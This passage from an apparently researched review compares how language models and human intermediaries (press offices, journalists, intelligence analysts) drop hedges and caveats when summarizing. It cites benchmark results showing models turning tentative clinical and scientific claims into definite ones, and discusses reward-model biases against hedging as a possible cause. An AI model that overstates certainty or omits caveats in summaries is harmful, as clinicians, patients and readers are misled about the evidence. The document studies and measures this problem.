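People seldom ask for a single sentence to be summarized, so Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents. The five smaller models paraphrased 500 scientific abstracts and summarized each in one sentence. They also paraphrased 800 X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The judge matched each claim in the output to its counterpart in the source, then compared the certainty of the two.

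The models changed claims from the abstracts less often than they had changed single sentences, at rates from 15.0% (GPT-5.4 nano) to 24.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). But their changes favored strengthening much more heavily, and they strengthened claims 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they weakened them. Even GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, which had strengthened and weakened single scientific sentences about equally often, mostly strengthened claims from the abstracts. In the X-ray reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2–5% of sentences, and they strengthened sentences 0.9 to 4.6 times as often as they weakened them.

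These results are weaker evidence than the single-sentence ones. No independent human reviewers have checked the matching step. The researchers tried the medical version of the judge on 160 constructed pairs, but they used the same pairs to improve its instructions. They had no such set for the abstracts. The published rates also combine one-sentence summaries with full-length paraphrases, so they don't show the results for the summaries alone.

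The judge compares only claims that appear in both texts, so the distortion rate doesn't change if a summary drops a tentative claim or the sentence that limits it. Du and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by first counting the claims that remained and then assessing how certain they still were.

### Clinical notes, statement by statement

Du and colleagues took their 1,200 documents from hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program found the 9,184 statements by searching for listed phrases, each tied to a medical condition, and sorted them into five levels.

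| Level | Typical wording | Statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out" | 706 |

Three models then wrote a brief summary of every document for the clinician taking over the patient's care, and a plain-language rewrite for the patient. The results here are for prompts with no specific instruction about uncertainty, though the prompt for the patient version did ask the model not to change the meaning.

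A statement survives if its condition appears in the output under the same or an equivalent name. Du and colleagues counted how many surviving statements kept their level of certainty and how many lost their hedge and became definite. They also found smaller shifts toward certainty in 4–6% of surviving statements and shifts away from it in 1–2%. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the product of the first two.

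| Model and output | Survive | Keep their level (of survivors) | Become definite (of survivors) | Arrive intact (of all) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.25 | 43.32 | 41.90 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 49.99 | 45.55 | 38.12 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53.44 | 44.36 | 37.88 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 32.82 | 33.64 | 44.96 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 46.54 | 38.98 | 42.65 | 18 |
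| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48.08 | 37.77 | 42.80 | 18 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries include about 55 of every 100 uncertain statements in the notes and leave out the other 45. They keep the original level of uncertainty in 43.32% of the included statements, or about 24 of the original 100 (0.5525 × 0.4332 = 0.239). They make another 23 definite.

Not all of the 45 missing statements are errors. The documents average 572 words, and a brief handover note has to leave things out, including many conditions the patient doesn't have. The 23 that became definite are more worrying, because the next clinician would read a suspicion as a diagnosis. However, that number depends on how the benchmark works.

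### Problems with the clinical benchmark

Thirty-five percent of the statements are plain negations such as "no pneumonia". These are not uncertain, so they have no hedge to lose. Dropping the word "no" would turn the statement into a claim that the patient has pneumonia, which is a much worse error than losing a hedge. It would be surprising if these models did that often.

A more likely explanation for some of the losses is that a word list misses reworded negations. The benchmark's list for this level includes "no", "denies" and "absent" but not "did not". Du and colleagues explain how they look for a condition in the output but not exactly how they assign its level there. If they use the same list, "The scan did not show pneumonia" would count as a definite statement that the patient has pneumonia, and so would an everyday hedge such as "It looks like pneumonia". Such errors would inflate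 only the "become definite" column, making the loss look more one-sided than it is.

The paper doesn't break these results down by level, so the size of the problem is unknown. Suppose Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries kept negations as often as other statements, so that negations made up 35% of the statements kept. If all of those negations were counted as having become definite, only about 10% of the hedged statements became definite. If none were, about 65% did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is too wide to use the 41.90% as an estimate of how often a model removes a hedge.

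The labels on the source notes contain errors too. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 statements and judged 82% of them correctly extracted. The levels also overlap, since "possible" and "could be" are listed under both "possibly present" and "mentioned only as something to check". "Suspicious for" is under "probably present" in the paper's main table but under "possibly present" in its full list.

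Finally, every surviving statement should have kept its level of certainty, become definite, or moved in one direction or the other. With the plain prompts, these four groups leave out about 8–16% of surviving statements, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to them.

Belem and colleagues' X-ray results are a useful comparison because they come from a judge that reads both sentences instead of relying on a word list. The models they tested strengthened 25–30% of the least certain sentences. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but the comparison suggests that Du and colleagues are right about the direction and that their "two in five" may be too high.

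### Why similarity scores miss the loss

Developers often test summaries with an automatic score for how close two texts are in meaning. Du and colleagues calculated one such score, BERTScore, for their models' outputs. It uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers, matches each word to the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. With plain prompts, the scores were between 82% and 85%, and a developer could not have told from them that so many statements had changed their level of certainty.

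This is unsurprising given how the score works. Suppose a summary drops "possible" from the phrase "possible pneumonia in the left lower lobe" in a note. Six of the seven words still match exactly, and "possible" counts for no more than "lower" does unless the developer gives it extra weight. A rewrite such as "You might have an infection low down in your left lung" keeps the doubt but shares few words with the note, so it would probably score lower.

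Belem and colleagues tested a related measure more directly by calculating how similar scientific sentences were to versions that models had edited to sound more or less certain. The typical similarity was close to 1, the maximum, despite the intended change in certainty.

A better approach is to ask about certainty explicitly. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty in its checklist for evaluating summaries. One is whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" and thereby overstates a conclusion, and another is whether it turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. These questions would catch "possible pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia", but they are less suited to catching a missing sentence about side effects.

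### Limitations and harms left out

Several studies have found that models leave out more than they invent. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, had 12 models summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits and compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date and the remedies sought. For the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.6% of the checklist information in its summaries matched the experts', but its summaries contained only 55.3% of what the experts had included. For ten of the 12 models, the first figure was at least ten percentage points higher than the second. The models did worst on rare items such as settlements. They left information out even though the prompt described what was on the checklist.

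Doctors have reported something similar. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of their patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but the inaccuracies they noted were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. They also found that one summary had changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) likewise attributes most failures to subtle distortion or over-interpretation and reports that outright invention was less common.

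People also leave things out of summaries. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated patient records, and raters preferred the AI summary overall in 25 of 70 cases. One advantage of the AI summaries in those cases was that they had not omitted important information. But the researchers selected those cases because the AI had done better, so they don't show which kind of summary omitted more across all 70.

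All four studies are about omissions in general, such as a missing settlement or medication, rather than missing caveats specifically. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) measures missing caveats most directly. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence, each with a summary for the public. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of 18 reviews and had it write new summaries. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group then assessed the new and published summaries without knowing which ones ChatGPT-4o had written.

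One of their ten criteria was whether the summary sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence. ChatGPT-4o's summaries met it in 23 of 36 assessments (64%), and the human summaries met it in 13 (36%). On this measure, the model left out fewer caveats than people summarizing their own reviews.

However, both the model and the people met the criterion for describing limitations least often. ChatGPT-4o's summaries sufficiently described the results in 94% of assessments and the limitations in 64%. The human summaries had a similar gap, at 61% and 36%. These are separate criteria, and the assessors may have been stricter about one of them, but results seem more likely than limitations to get into a summary.

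The comparison with people somewhat favors the model. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues wrote a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance and revised it after early versions led ChatGPT to omit content or change its meaning. Someone who types "summarize this" may get a worse result. The two editorial assessors also co-wrote the study, and 18 reviews is a small sample.

A summary can also describe limitations without preserving Cochrane's grade for the certainty of the evidence, because Cochrane summaries can express that grade entirely through the wording of the conclusion. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* gives some of the recommended phrases. If the evidence is of high certainty and the effect is large, the summary can say that a treatment "causes a large reduction" in some outcome. If the certainty is very low, it should say "It is unclear if" the treatment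 has an effect. A model could therefore change the reported grade just by rewording the second phrase.

The evidence on omitted harms is weaker. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, reviewers who did not know which model had written each text often complained that safety information was lacking. But the models also cited studies that don't exist, so the task tested their knowledge as much as their ability to condense a source, and a model could have left out a side effect because it lacked the information.

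Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, came closer to a test of condensing. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 1,800 summaries of clinical trials from registry records. One person scored 51 outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average, 1.55, was for unsupported claims. The average for selective reporting, or emphasizing favorable results, was 2.71, which is close to the top score. Williams still takes it as a sign that the models tended to present trials favorably, but one person's scores for 51 outputs can't settle the question. The study is also a poor test of omitted harms, because the records had no separate field for side effects, and a model could leave out a harm only if it appeared among the trial's outcomes or in its description.

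Models can also restore information about harms that an abstract left out. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* tested GPT-4o on abstracts of surgical trials, which often fail to mention side effects or how patients were assigned to treatments. The researchers had the model rewrite each abstract from the text of the trial, under tight constraints, and scored the abstracts on 14 items that a trial report should contain. The rewritten abstracts scored higher than the originals on all 14, including harms.

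## How people who pass on reports compare

People drop qualifiers too. Cochrane's writers described the limits of the evidence less often than ChatGPT-4o did, and researchers had documented similar losses in press releases and news stories well before language models were widely used. Two other studies compare people and models directly, one on scope and one on certainty, but neither gave people and models the same task.

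### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

The organizational theorists James March and Herbert Simon called the general problem "uncertainty absorption" in their book *Organizations* (1958). It occurs when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. Suppose an engineer reads the logs of 12 pumps, some of them incomplete, and tells the plant manager that the new seal works. The manager then tells the director that leaks will fall. The director doesn't have the logs to check this, and can only decide how far to trust the people below. March and Simon pointed out that whoever draws the inference gains a good deal of influence, since everyone further along treats it as a fact.

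Nobody in this example has lied, and the engineer's summary is useful because the director would not have time to read every log. *Information and Communication in Organizations*, by the economists Deimen and Szalay, models how information can be lost without deceit: people who see the facts reduce them to an expectation that contains only what is relevant to themselves. An engineer whose pumps all run at 50 °C has no reason to remember that a seal failed above 80 °C, so may never mention it to a director who also owns hotter pumps.

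### From paper to press release to news

Science news is the best place to measure these losses, because the paper, the press release and the news story all survive in writing. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 health-related releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three changes:

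- advice to readers that was more direct than any in the paper
- a stronger causal claim than the paper made from correlational data
- a result from animals, cells or simulations presented as a result about people

A seven-step scale ranked causal claims by strength, with "linked to" below "might increase" and "might increase" below "increases". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the paper's.

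The same group repeated the study twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from leading journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from the same universities, issued in 2014 and 2015. The table gives the percentages.

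| Releases | Change | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after any other release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| | Causal claim | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| | Animals to people | 36 | 86 | 10 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| | Causal claim | 21 | 80 | 26 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51 | 49 | 60 |
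| | Causal claim | 27 | 82 | 16 |
| | Animals to people | 21 | 72 | 9 |

The figures in the causal rows vary little. About four in five stories exaggerated when the press release had done so, compared with roughly one in five otherwise. In the 2011 university sample, this means that about 70% of the exaggerated causal stories followed a release that already exaggerated. Much of the hype was in the text that universities sent to journalists, which scientists normally approve, though journalists get most of the blame.

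These are correlations, and an exciting finding could lead a press officer and a journalist to overstate it independently. Copying is the more likely explanation, since journalists routinely take material from press releases.

The figures in the advice rows vary much more, and the link disappeared in the later university sample. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, the release counts as exaggerated because it gives advice that the paper didn't. Counting every change of tense as an overgeneralization has a similar problem.

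All three studies use the paper as the standard, but a paper can itself overstate its data. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues studied "spin", meaning an emphasis on the benefits of a treatment, in 70 press releases and 41 news stories. They found that spin in the releases and news stories was probably related to spin in the conclusions of the paper's abstract. According to Sumner and colleagues, only four news stories had spin when the abstract had none.

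Earlier work on cancer genetics attributes more of the loss to journalists. *Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases with 71 news stories. According to Sumner and colleagues, it found that two-thirds of the claims in the releases were at least as deterministic as those in the news, so about a third became more deterministic in the news. The same three researchers later had a panel of genetics experts rate the accuracy of news from 2004 to 2007. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* reports that claims in the releases were likely to be more accurate than claims in the stories, though writing the releases also introduced errors. These results and those of Sumner and colleagues can both be right, because experts rating accuracy can mark down any mistake, while Sumner and colleagues counted only three kinds.

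### Changes in both directions

The British studies counted only changes that made a claim stronger, so they can't show whether people also weaken claims. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, looked for changes in both directions. They paired about 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with sentences about them from news stories or tweets. People with a degree in the field or a related one rated how certainly each text stated the finding, on a four-point scale.

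The level of certainty differed in 60% of pairs. It rose in 33%, among both news stories and tweets, slightly more than the roughly 27% in which it fell. Most changes were to a neighboring level, such as from "somewhat certain" to "certain". When the researchers merged the middle levels, 13% of the uncertain findings had become certain and 15% of the certain ones had become uncertain.

Changes in scope were more one-sided. News sentences were broader than the paper's in 42.5% of pairs and narrower in 28.5%. For tweets, the figures were 67.4% and 16.5%, perhaps because tweets have little room for details of the sample.

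The 60% is probably too high. The raters agreed only weakly on certainty (a kappa of 0.20) and rated each text on its own, so two equally certain sentences could easily end up on different levels. Wührl and colleagues combined several ratings, giving more weight to reliable raters, which reduces the problem but is unlikely to remove it.

### Whether caution costs coverage

People who write press releases may leave out caveats for fear that journalists will ignore a cautious release or cut the caveat anyway. Sumner and colleagues tested this in their 2016 paper by pooling the 996 university and journal releases. Only 62 (14%) of the 428 releases about correlational findings had a caveat about cause. Of those 62, 63% led to at least one news story, compared with 47% of the rest. Releases with a caveat about advice led to news stories 48% of the time, compared with 56% for those without one,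 a difference that could easily be chance.

Caveats also reached the news. When a release had a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories included one, compared with 10% when it didn't. That is encouraging for press officers, but it also means that more than half of the stories left the caveat out after a single pass. (The paper's abstract gives an odds ratio of 9.5 for this comparison and its main text gives 7.6. The percentages fit 7.6.)

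Cautious releases might differ from others in ways that also attract journalists, so the group ran a randomized trial. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) collected health releases from nine British press offices just before the offices issued them. They randomly assigned 312 releases to four treatments. For each release, they either matched the strength of the main claims to the evidence, added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, did both, or swapped an irrelevant word for a synonym. The press offices could accept or refuse the changes.

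Coverage hardly differed between the groups. It was 55% whether or not the researchers had tried to adjust the claims, and 53% and 56% in the two groups compared to test the added sentence. But the trial was a weak test because the groups ended up more alike than planned. Press offices turned down 45 of the 111 sentences they were offered, and many releases in the control group were already cautious.

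Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by what they finally contained, which gives up the benefit of random assignment. Releases with a statement about cause and effect got coverage 66% of the time, compared with 52% for those without one. The statement appeared in 20% of the stories that followed a release containing it, and in almost none of the others. That 20% is lower than the earlier study's 46% partly because the trial counted only statements about whether the research could show cause, while the earlier study counted any caveat to the claim.

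Exaggeration may sometimes help a press release get news coverage. The three British studies found no significant link between exaggeration and wider coverage, but a Dutch study of 129 university releases, described by Bratton and colleagues, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely as others to make the news. The lower end of the confidence interval was 1.02, so the effect could be tiny, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that the British result holds everywhere.

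### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs for policymakers, and a few days later the CIA published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined both in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq.

Some uncertainty had disappeared before the estimate reached any policymaker. The committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. It also described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments". Each analyst treated a predecessor's inference as evidence, which is close to what March and Simon had described in 1958.

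The white paper then dropped qualifiers that the classified estimate had kept.

| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
| --- | --- |
| "We judge that" Iraq has continued its weapons programs | Iraq has continued its weapons programs |
| "Although we have little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500 | Iraq probably has a few hundred metric tons |
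| Air Force intelligence disputes that Iraq's new drones are mainly for delivering chemical and biological weapons | No mention of the dispute |
| The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubt that certain aluminum tubes are for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists doubt it, with no agencies named |

The first row shows the loss of a hedge, the second a note on how thin the evidence was, and the third a caveat. In the fourth, the dissent remains, but without the detail that would have shown readers how seriously to take it. The committee said the agencies that dissented on the drones and the tubes were widely regarded as the leading experts on those questions. It concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to a public that couldn't read the original.

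Secrecy can justify leaving some things out of a public version, such as how an agency got its information, but it hardly justifies deleting "we judge", which reveals nothing about sources. The committee investigated this estimate because it had turned out to be badly wrong, so the case is not evidence of how often intelligence reports lose their caveats. It does show that many experienced readers can miss the loss when the difference between a judgment and a fact matters a great deal.

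### Model summaries and expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for other experts. They collected 600 model summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles that *Journal Watch* had covered. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 100 through the API, ChatGPT-4 wrote 300 in three rounds, and ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 100 each. They then applied the same coding scheme as for the abstracts.

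The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the *Journal Watch* summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The *Journal Watch* summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure (p = 0.309).

Peters and Chin-Yee describe their main result as "nearly five times more likely", but this figure, like the "39 times" for LLaMA 3.3, is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. It also averages over systems that behaved very differently. The following comparison with *Journal Watch* uses odds ratios converted from the paper's regression coefficients.

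| Model | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, API | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, three rounds | 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

GPT-4 Turbo's p-value was 0.017, above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.0125 for this part of the analysis. They did not include any Claude model, although Claude's summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts. With different models, the combined figure could have been 2 or 20.

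The human result is also uncertain. The odds ratio for *Journal Watch* against the original articles was about 1.3, and the published standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.4. The experts may have kept almost perfectly to the scope of the articles, or they may have widened it a fair amount without the study detecting it.

A larger difficulty is that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts were writing for readers who know how much the choice of patients matters. The models received only a request for a titled summary, with no description of the reader and no role to play. The analysis also did not adjust for length, though a longer summary has more room for trial details and more sentences in which to generalize.

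House style may also matter. Peters and Chin-Yee note that top medical journals often prefer the past tense for results. A summary written in the past tense has a good chance of counting as restricted, even if it has other faults.

Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* is probably a demanding standard. They expect more overgeneralization from university media offices and marketing departments, which have stronger reasons to attract attention. The figure of 4.85 therefore comes from comparing some models from 2023 to 2025 with what may be an unusually careful group of people. A comparison with ordinary press releases could have given quite a different result. Writing for doctors doesn't guarantee care, though. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* found that news on the website of the German physicians' official journal also presented associations as causes.

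### Model rewrites and human science news

Belem and colleagues compared how language models and real news stories changed the certainty of the same 397 findings. Using a judge model, they found a change in 44.3–75.3% of the models' news rewrites and 23.9% of the sentences from real news stories. The findings and the news sentences came from an existing collection of matched pairs.

This comparison is tidier than the *Journal Watch* one because it uses the same findings and the same judge. Belem and colleagues still call it, with good reason, a check on magnitude rather than a controlled comparison.

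The journalists wrote whole articles. They could talk to the scientists, quote them, and put a caveat in the next paragraph, where a comparison of single sentences would miss it. They could also keep the paper's wording. The collection contains some news sentences almost identical to the paper's, and any of these among the 397 would lower the human rate. The models were given one sentence and told to rewrite it as one sentence.

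The choice of pairs also favors the journalists. Belem and colleagues used only news sentences that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 for matching the content of the finding. A journalist's sentence that drastically changed the finding would tend to score lower and be excluded. They did not filter the models' rewrites this way.

The human rate also depends heavily on who measures it. Wührl and colleagues drew their pairs from the same collection, but included tweets and excluded the near-identical sentences, and found a rate of 60%. Their raters scored each text separately, whereas the judge compared the two side by side and could answer that there was no clear difference. The 23.9% figure is therefore useful for comparison with the same judge's scores for models, but it is a poor estimate of how often science journalists change certainty.

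The comparison also provides little evidence about serious distortions. Belem and colleagues report that 4.3–15.6% of the models' pairs were "clearly" different, but they give no such figure for the journalists. They also don't say how many of the journalists' changes made a claim stronger. The comparison shows at most that these models, given this prompt, changed certainty more often than the journalists did.

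The evidence doesn't show whether models or people are generally worse at preserving hedges and caveats. Settling that would require giving both the same documents, reader, word limit and instructions. The Cochrane study of plain-language summaries came closest of the three studies to doing this. In it, the model described limitations better than people did, but the study was small.

### Similar errors, different circumstances

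People and models tend to err in the same direction. Both broaden results more often than they narrow them, and both raise the certainty of claims somewhat more often than they lower it. In Wührl and colleagues' data, people raised certainty only about 1.2 times for every time they lowered it. The ratio was 1.5 to 2 for most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested on scientific sentences. The methods are too different for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that the tendency began with models.

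People who pass on reports can have different motives for exaggerating. In 2011, 36% of university press releases about animal and laboratory research exaggerated its relevance to people, compared with 11% of journal press releases. Sumner and colleagues suggest that universities, unlike journals, may have been reluctant to draw attention to their animal laboratories. By 2014–15 the university rate had fallen to 21%, possibly because many institutions had signed an agreement to be open about animal research. If so, some of the exaggeration served to conceal animal research, and a change of policy reduced it.

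Criticism may also have made press offices more careful. Adams and colleagues found that press offices were already using more cautious headlines and claims during the trial than in the two years before it. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report a similar improvement after the original research.

Much human exaggeration may not need a motive. In interviews, press officers described a strong obligation to avoid hype, and Sumner and colleagues think that many small exaggerations come from trying to write shorter, plainer sentences. Anyone who asks a language model for a short, plain summary is asking for the same kind of writing, so the model may exaggerate too, even though it has no laboratory to protect or rival university to outdo.

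Scale is the other likely difference. If fifty assistants each summarize one report for a director, some will overstate and others will be too cautious, and the director may learn whose summaries to distrust. A single model writing all fifty would bring the same tendencies to every summary. Peters and Chin-Yee's repeated tests suggest these tendencies are fairly stable, so asking the same model for a second summary is a poor check on the first.

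Human intermediaries aren't fully independent of one another either. Taylor, Long and colleagues (2015), in *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases*, traced 312 news reports on a single study linking processed meat to pancreatic cancer. Three texts, including the journal's own press release, appeared to account for the content of more than 85% of them. Many reports were verbatim or moderately edited copies, so a reader who consulted several newspapers could easily have read the same press release several times. The press release met 5 of 11 quality criteria, while another of the three texts, a page on the British health website NHS Choices, met 10.

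Copying a press release spreads its faults through the coverage of one study. The next study will have a different press release, perhaps by a more careful writer. But a model that tends to turn "may" into "is" can do so in reports on unrelated subjects, from processed meat to pump seals. How much this matters in practice is still unknown, because these studies compared individual summaries, not whole offices that rely on one model.

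## Why models strengthen claims

Nobody has yet established why language models tend to strengthen the claims they rewrite. Researchers have suggested that hedges disappear when a text gets shorter, that a model's own view of a claim affects the rewrite, that models imitate confident kinds of writing, that training on human preferences discourages hedging, and that models fail to recognize hedges. Tests so far have weakened some of these explanations.

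### Shortening

Hedges take up words, so a request for a shorter text may lead a model to drop them. Belem and colleagues tested this explanation by regressing added certainty on the change in length in their single-sentence rewrites, controlling for the model and for how close the rewrite stayed to the source's meaning. The news task was still associated with added certainty after the adjustment for length, with a coefficient of 0.74. If the regression was logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of added certainty were about twice as high in that task.

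This, together with the inflated claims found in rewrites nearly as long as the source, makes it unlikely that pressure to shorten is the whole explanation. Even these rewrites could have lost hedges, though, because changing "may be" to "is" removes only one word.

The clinical results of Du and colleagues are also evidence against shortening as the main cause. Brevity matters more in a handover summary than in a plain-language version for a patient, yet all three models kept the original level of certainty more often in the summaries. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the benchmark may recognize clinical hedges better than everyday ones.

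### Prior belief

A model might strengthen claims that fit what it learned in training and weaken those that don't. If its training data often included the claim that exercise lowers blood pressure, the model might change "may lower" to "lowers".

Belem and colleagues tested the belief explanation on their set of scientific findings. They asked models about each claim, combined the answers into a score for how strongly the model supported or opposed it, and compared the scores with the direction and size of the changes in certainty. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was about −0.1, on a scale from −1, where one ranking reverses the other, to 1, where they match perfectly. Ignoring ties, this means that for two claims picked at random, the one the model supported more was also the one it strengthened more only about 45% of the time. If belief explained the strengthening, this figure should be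 well above 50%.

This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the idea, although a single overall correlation could hide an effect in one model or one field. A related explanation also remains open, that a model may have seen a confident phrasing so often that it reproduces it regardless of how it answers when asked whether the claim is true. Belem and colleagues suggest this may be why models changed scientific findings more than X-ray reports. Many papers discuss the same scientific question, but a sentence about one patient's lungs is new to the model.

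### Learned style

Models may learn from their training data how different kinds of writing treat uncertainty, and apply those habits whenever a prompt calls for that kind of writing. Science journalists often state results confidently, academics hedge routinely, and radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt.

The news results partly fit this explanation. In Belem and colleagues' tests, switching from paraphrase to news raised the distortion rate by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both models tended to open with "Scientists have" or "Researchers have" and to use verbs such as "discovered". The rate rose only 7 points for GPT-5.4 nano, which mostly kept the scientists' own "We find".

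But imitation of journalists can't fully explain why models strengthen claims, because they also did so in plain paraphrases, when the prompt didn't mention news. And GPT-5.4 weakened more news sentences than it strengthened, so the same request for news style can have opposite effects in different models.

The gap between science and radiology is harder to interpret because the prompts differed. The prompt for paraphrasing single scientific sentences included an instruction to "avoid copying phrases" from the source, but the radiology prompt did not. A model that can't reuse "may be strongest" has to find other words, which could easily be more or less certain. In the tests on whole documents, however, only the radiology prompt banned copying, and models still changed claims from abstracts far more often. The ban is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the document results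 are less well validated and combine several tasks.

The X-ray reports had 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so a shortage of hedges doesn't explain the difference either. The remaining possible explanations are radiology's conventions and the model's lack of prior knowledge about the patient. One could distinguish between these by giving models invented scientific findings in ordinary academic prose, since the models would have no prior knowledge of the findings.

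Models may also have a style of their own. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. All three models moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked for minimal changes. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the student's reason, changing it from the perks not outweighing the cons to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits.

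That example shows a lost hedge, but the study doesn't show that changes usually made claims more certain. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini to write an essay were more likely to end up neutral on the question. A shared style can make writing blander as well as more confident.

### Training on human preferences

When developers train a language model on human preferences, they often use raters' choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers as the raters probably would. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. If raters mark down hedged answers even slightly, the language model may learn to hedge less, and this could carry over into summaries.

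The best-known evidence that preference training makes models express more certainty comes from models now several generations old. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to show how confident they were. They compared three versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training, and Llama 2 models before and after tuning. The versions without preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while those with it expressed certainty more often.

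Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model by pairing questions about capital cities with the openings of possible answers. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged openings such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. In the human ratings behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common among the rejected texts, so the raters preferred plain statements to hedges but did not favor emphatic certainty.

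This could matter for summaries because deleting "may" from a claim turns it into a plain statement. But Zhou and colleagues studied question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt. A rater who dislikes "I think it's Nouakchott" might still want the "may" in a summary of a drug trial. One of the four sets of ratings compared summaries, but the published percentages combine all four.

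Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. These tests again used answers to questions, not summaries.

Preference training can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that describes images, before and after training on preferences derived from another language model's ratings. The share of responses containing a hedge rose on all three test sets. On one of them, the number of phrases such as "appears to be" rose from 649 to 1,252, and the number of phrases such as "seems to be" rose from 82 to 315. The researchers think the model learned to hedge more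 because the rating model favored hedging.

Two other studies fit this explanation. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model scored hedges more favorably after training on pairs in which the preferred answer tended to have more of them, though those answers were also longer. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a training method for image captions, includes a penalty for excessive hedging because a model could otherwise get a better score from the judge by hedging systematically.

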